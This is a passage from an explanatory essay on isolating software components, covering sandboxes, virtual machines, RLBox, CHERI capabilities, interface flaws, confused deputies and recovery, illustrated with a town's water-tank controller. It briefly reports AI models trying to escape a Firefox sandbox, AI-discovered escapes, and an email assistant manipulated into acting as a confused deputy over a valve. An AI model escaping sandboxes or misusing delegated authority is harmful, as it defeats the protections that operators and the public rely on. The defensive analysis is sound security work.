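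The engineers also found many failed attempts to escape in the models' logs. Researchers had previously escaped by tampering with prototypes, the templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla had responded by freezing the prototypes in the privileged process, which stopped the models when they tried the same approach. This is better evidence for the defence than an absence of reported attacks, because capable models had tried to get past it.

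### Virtual machines

A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own operating system. The hypervisor that keeps virtual machines apart can be much smaller than an ordinary operating system, so there is less code to attack.

Qubes OS divides a desktop computer into virtual machines. The operator could keep the command program in one and browse the web in another. The network card and USB devices can have their own virtual machines, and the virtual machine that controls the desktop has no network connection. If a contractor sends a suspicious attachment, the operator can open it in a disposable virtual machine, which Qubes deletes afterwards. Qubes can also make a PDF safer by having a disposable virtual machine draw the pages and send back only the pixels in a simple format.

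This takes a lot of memory, and the project recommends at least 16 gigabytes. It also takes discipline, because the user has to decide what belongs in each virtual machine and approve transfers between them. An operator who copies a stranger's command into the command program's virtual machine has bypassed the isolation. Qubes remains a niche system, but cloud companies almost universally use virtual machines to separate their customers.

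### Isolation inside a single process

Running a small library in its own process is too cumbersome. Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021) gives the example of the browser's XML parser, which nobody would seriously consider moving into a separate process. Each process takes up a fixed amount of memory, and programmers have to rewrite the code so that the browser and the library can work without waiting for each other.

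Firefox instead uses a tool called RLBox:

1. The build system compiles the library into WebAssembly, a format whose programs can't jump to arbitrary outside code or use memory beyond a set region.
2. It translates the result back into C and compiles it with the rest of Firefox. The two restrictions survive this translation.
3. RLBox marks every value that comes out of the library as untrusted, and programmers have to check it before the browser uses it.

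*Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer (Extended Version)* (2020), by the developers of RLBox, reports that pages took 3 percent longer to load with an early version, compared with 13 percent when each library had its own process. Memory use rose temporarily by 25 percent, compared with 18 percent for separate processes.

Firefox now isolates six libraries like this on most processors, according to Mozilla's *RLBox sandboxing*. One is Expat, the XML parser in which Claude found a memory error. RLBox should confine such an error to the parser. But the method doesn't suit components that share a lot of memory with the rest of the browser, or that can't tolerate even a small slowdown.

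### Hardware capabilities

Researchers at Cambridge and SRI International have designed CHERI, a set of processor extensions that isolate code at a much finer scale. In an ordinary processor, a pointer is a number, so an attacker who can change the number can make it point anywhere. CHERI replaces pointers with *capabilities*, which also record the range of memory a program may use and what it may do there.

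A program that holds a capability for addresses 1,000 to 1,099 can derive one for addresses 1,020 to 1,029, but not one that reaches 1,100. It also can't forge a capability from ordinary numbers, because the processor keeps a hidden mark on each genuine one and removes the mark if anything overwrites it. With suitable bounds, the Dolby and JBIG2 decoders would have crashed when they tried to write past the end of their buffers, instead of corrupting other memory.

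Capabilities are twice the size of ordinary 64-bit pointers. Early tests on Morello, a prototype processor from Arm, showed a slowdown of roughly 15 percent on standard benchmarks, which the Cambridge researchers thought a mature design could reduce to about 3 percent. CHERI hasn't reached ordinary phones or laptops, but SCI Semiconductor has been developing small CHERI processors for embedded devices. These probably suit a tank controller better than phone or laptop chips would.

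### New walls create new interfaces

Isolated parts still have to exchange data. If programmers split an existing program, code that used to receive data from another trusted part of the program may now receive it from an attacker.

*Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this goes wrong. It considered 39 ways of dividing 25 popular applications with 36 internal interfaces. Some were "sandboxes", which protect the application from a risky part such as an image library. Others were "safeboxes", which protect a sensitive part, such as the code that holds encryption keys, from everything else.

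For each division, they assumed that an attacker already controlled one side. A fuzzer altered the data it sent across, including function arguments, return values and shared memory, while another tool watched for memory errors on the other side. The tests produced 15,371 crashes, which the researchers traced to 629 distinct flaws, 379 in sandboxes and 250 in safeboxes. Only three of the 39 divisions had no flaws. More than three quarters had at least one flaw involving an improper write to the other side's memory.

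Interfaces with more functions did not tend to have more flaws. The Apache web server passes requests to its add-on modules through a single function, but one such interface had 71 flaws. That function passes a structure with more than 75 fields, many of which point to other complicated structures. An interface for writing XML files had 47 functions and no flaws, because the application sends data to the library and uses nothing that comes back. A designer who wants a small interface should therefore look at how much the data can express and which way it flows, more than at the number of functions.

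These numbers come from software that nobody had prepared for division, so a carefully designed product should do much better. But 16 of the 39 divisions came from published proposals for isolating software, and most of those proposals offered no protection against this kind of flaw.

Later work on Linux produced similar results. Drivers, the programs that operate hardware devices, make up about 70 percent of the Linux kernel's source code, so isolating them is attractive. *SoK: Understanding the Attack Surface in Device Driver Isolation Frameworks* (Huang et al., 2024) analysed 11 drivers and found an average of 33 potential flaws in the interface between each driver and the kernel. Extra protections reduced this average only to about 28. If the kernel shared everything within reach, one network driver could have accessed roughly 999,000 data fields, although the driver and kernel needed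 to share only about 2,000.

Products designed for isolation also have such flaws, though apparently far fewer. One of the AI-discovered escapes from Firefox used a gap in the code that checks values leaving RLBox. In May 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8580* (2026) recorded a memory error in the system that carries messages between Chrome's processes. The error could have let a web page escape the sandbox.

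AI may make interfaces easier to repair. In *Compartmentalization-Aware Automated Program Repair*, Hu, Sun and Olivier (2026) describe a system in which a fuzzer finds a flaw, a language model writes a repair, and the fuzzer then attacks the repaired program. The fuzzer runs again because a repair might reject an empty pointer but still accept one that leads to invalid memory. So far they have tried the system on only one sample flaw.

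### The compiler that overwrote the bills

An attacker doesn't always need to corrupt the other side's memory. Lefeuvre and colleagues stole an encryption key from a safebox by using its encryption function, which takes the addresses of a message and a key. The attacker gives the address of the secret key as the message, and the address of a key he knows as the key. The safebox then encrypts its own secret and returns the result, which the attacker can decrypt.

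The safebox had authority that the attacker lacked, and used it on his behalf. A program in this position is called a confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, who describes an accident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

1. Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler had permission to write there so that it could record statistics about its use.
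2. Users could give the compiler the name of a file in which to save debugging information.
3. The company's billing records were also in SYSX. A user learned the name of that file and gave it to the compiler.
4. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and let it replace the billing records with debugging information.

The user couldn't have overwritten the file directly. The compiler had no obvious mistake either, and had been correct until somebody gave it the extra permission. It couldn't refuse to write in SYSX, because some users might have a legitimate reason to save files there. Hardy concluded that the compiler had two sources of authority, its own and the user's, and no way to specify which one it was using.

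His remedy was to have the user hand over a capability for the output file instead of its name. A capability both identifies the file and gives permission to write to it. A user with no right to change the billing records would have had no capability for them to hand over. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* explain that a Unix program can do something similar by passing along a file it has already opened.

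CHERI does the same for memory. It should prevent the attack on the encryption key, as long as the attacker never receives a capability for the memory that holds the key. But a program can't use capabilities to check whether a number is true or whether requests are arriving in the right order. An email assistant with permission to move the valve can also be a confused deputy, a problem that CaMeL's labels are meant to address.

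### One flaw that breaches several walls

Isolated parts that run on the same processor all depend on it. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated this problem too, and advised designers to minimise the mechanisms that users share, because each one could leak information between them.

In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, a variant of the Spectre attack that lets a customer's virtual machine read the memory of the program that manages it on the host computer. It affected several generations of AMD processors and some older Intel ones. On one AMD processor it leaked 32 bytes a second, which is slow, but many encryption keys are 32 bytes or shorter. Clearing the processor's record of past branches at the right moments prevents the attack and usually slows the system by about 1 percent.

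The same month, researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam described an attack on Google's cloud that read a web server's private key from another virtual machine. The attack combined two known weaknesses in older Intel processors. Defenders had thought one was under control and the other was harmless on its own.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault defeats several protections. Suppose an attacker has to get through three barriers to reach the valve, and has a 10 percent chance at each. If the barriers are independent, his overall chance is

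$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

Now suppose there is also a 2 percent chance that the processor has a flaw that gets him through all three. His chance becomes

$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.001 \approx 0.021$$

which is about 21 times higher. The town has several ways to reduce it:

| Change | Attacker's chance |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1% |
| Add a fourth barrier on the same processor | 2.0% |
| Halve the chance of a shared flaw | 1.1% |
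| Move one of the three barriers to a different kind of processor | 0.3% |

The last option works best because an attacker who can exploit the shared flaw still has to get through one barrier another way. For a town, this might just mean running the command program on a separate, cheap computer.

Even barriers that share no hardware are rarely independent when someone is trying to break them. Three pumps wear out without anyone trying to make them fail together, but an attacker who gets through one barrier then attacks the next, and can practise on his own copy of the system until he can get through every barrier. If thousands of towns use the same design, he can also choose one where a barrier is misconfigured.

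Attackers also differ in skill. Suppose nine out of ten are amateurs with a 1 percent chance at each barrier, and one in ten is an expert with a 91 percent chance. The average at each barrier is still 10 percent, but the chance that a randomly chosen attacker gets through all three is

$$0.9 \times 0.01^3 + 0.1 \times 0.91^3 \approx 0.075$$

This is 75 times the figure for independent barriers, although each barrier is just as strong on average. Getting through the first barrier is a strong sign that the attacker is an expert, so the other two are less likely to stop him. A capable AI attacker would resemble the expert, and many people could run copies of it.

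### What division achieves

Dividing a system does more to limit the damage from a breach than to prevent one. If each of the four programs in the control room has an independent 10 percent chance of being breached, an attacker has about a 34 percent chance of getting into at least one. When the programs share their privileges, he has the same chance of reaching the valve. With perfect isolation, his chance of reaching it falls to 10 percent, because he has to breach the command program itself. He is still as likely to get into at least one program, but much more likely to get only old sensor readings.

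The remaining 10 percent can be reduced further if the command program needs little outside input. It could accept only a number that the operator types, which would make it small enough to verify. The other three programs could then remain as complicated as they are now, so division and small verified interfaces work well together.

Division helps least when one part must both act on outside information and have a lot of authority. If the town lets its assistant adjust the tank in response to email, engineers can put the email program and the command program in separate virtual machines, but requests still have to pass from one to the other. A program that installs updates has the same problem.

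The town can still divide the authority itself. For example, a separate float switch could shut the valve at 90 percent, whatever the assistant requests. An attacker who controlled the assistant couldn't flood the street but could still leave the town without water.

### Returning to a known good state

Isolation limits how far an attacker gets. Restoring software from a clean copy can also limit how long the attacker keeps access. Suppose the control room's computer does this every night. An attacker who breaks in at a random time then keeps access for 12 hours on average, whereas the SolarWinds attackers had months. Scheduled restoration also works when nobody has noticed the breach, which is useful since a skilled attacker may erase the evidence.

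The clean copy has to be somewhere the attacker can't change it, such as read-only memory. It also has to cover everything the attacker might have altered, including the firmware that starts the computer. Any data that carries over can let the attacker back in. For example, if the malicious email is still in the mailbox, the operator may open it again the next morning.

Restoring the software also restores the flaw that let the attacker in. An automated attack could exploit the flaw again within seconds, so somebody has to find and repair it. The town also has to replace any stolen keys, because the attacker still has them.

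Recovery can also introduce a flaw. The web server nginx does most of its work in low-privilege worker processes under a more privileged master. If a worker crashes, the master releases the worker's locks on shared memory so that the other workers don't wait forever. Lefeuvre and colleagues found that an attacker who controlled a worker could tamper with a lock and then crash the worker on purpose, which made the master corrupt its own memory. The flaw had been there for about ten years, though the damage was limited because the attacker had little control over the result.

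Restarting one part while the others continue can also leave the parts with inconsistent information. The 2024 survey of compartmentalization found that few research projects had tackled this problem. The tank controller is an easy case, because it stores little besides its target and can read the water level again when it restarts. A lending platform like Mango Markets is much harder, since restoring its software would not bring back money it had already paid out.
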